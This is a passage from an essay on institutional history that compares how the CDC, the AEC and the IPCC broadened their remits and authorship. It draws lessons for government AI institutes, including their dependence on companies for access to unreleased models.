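The mix of countries the authors come from has changed much more. In 1990 they came from only about 20 countries. Almost 30% were from the United States, and just 11% worked in the global south (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). By 2023 they came from 87 countries, the American share had fallen to about 10%, and the global south's had risen to 38%. The global south's share will be 42% for the next set of reports, due by 2029 (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation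 from global south*). It is still lowest in the physical science group, perhaps partly because climate modelling needs expensive computers.

Much of this change was deliberate. Each working group has one head from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected leaders consider regional balance when choosing among them. But the leaders can choose only from the names they receive. In the panel's survey about its 2007 reports, only half of the developing countries that replied had nominated anyone, compared with over 90% of the developed ones.

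The panel still draws many authors from the United States, its most powerful member, despite a recent dispute with the American government. In February 2025 President Trump withdrew the American delegation from a planning meeting and ordered some federal scientists to stop work on the assessments. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which supplied eight authors in the previous cycle, now has one, listed as retired. The total number of authors from the United States fell by only about a quarter, from 74 to 55, because most worked elsewhere.

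The founding structure therefore seems to explain the balance of subjects, while the member governments and the panel's leaders seem to explain the change in authors' countries. But causes, effects and remedies may be the obvious way to divide the subject, and a panel designed today might choose the same groups. The IPCC also assesses existing research, so its reports depend partly on what universities and funders have chosen to study. A count of authors also doesn't show who has the most influence within a chapter, because a chapter with ten authors from ten countries may rely on two of them for most of the text.

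### Comparing these bodies with AI institutes

All three bodies broadened their work when someone deliberately brought in people from outside the founding group: epidemiologists at the CDC, Gofman's biologists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, and scientists from poorer countries at the IPCC. At the CDC and the AEC, some of the new work then offended powerful people. The CDC's firearm research cost $2.6 million a year and Tamplin's group at Livermore had thirteen staff, so both were easy to cut without disturbing the rest of the agency. A small team working on a new subject at an AI institute would be similarly vulnerable to cuts, especially if its results embarrassed a minister or a large company.

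The AEC's history is most relevant to the American AI centre, which also has to help an industry and test its products. The centre has no power to license anything, so the conflict is milder. But its managers could still find it easier to fund the spread of AI than tests that might slow it down.

The agencies' early agendas were a poor guide to their later ones. The CDC's 1949 budget suggested that it would remain a malaria agency. That same year, the AEC had no civilian nuclear industry to promote or regulate, because the law didn't yet allow one. The AI institutes' first three years may be just as misleading about their later work.

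These cases are also a biased sample. The CDC and the IPCC have survived for decades, and the AEC was important enough for its successors to employ historians. Bodies that kept to a narrow task and closed when it ended are harder to find, and studying them might show that founding remits matter more than these cases suggest. Much of the evidence on the CDC and the AEC comes from official historians, who may be kinder to their agencies than outsiders would be.

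The older bodies differ most from AI institutes in their access to what they study. The CDC received reports from many states, so if one had refused to cooperate, only that state's data would have been missing. The AEC owned test reactors, and no company could run a nuclear power station without its licence. IPCC authors mostly read published work. An AI institute can usually test an unreleased model only if one of a few companies agrees, and the White House can obstruct this, as it did in September 2026. So an institute could have a broad remit, the right staff and a willing minister and still be unable to follow the CDC's path.

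The CDC's methods would reduce this dependence on companies for harms that appear in everyday use. If hospitals reported every teenager admitted in a mental health crisis after months of heavy chatbot use, investigators could compare these patients with similar teenagers who had stayed well. Families could hand over the chat histories without any company's agreement. But investigators would probably need the company's records to find out how many other users had the same kind of conversation and came to no harm.
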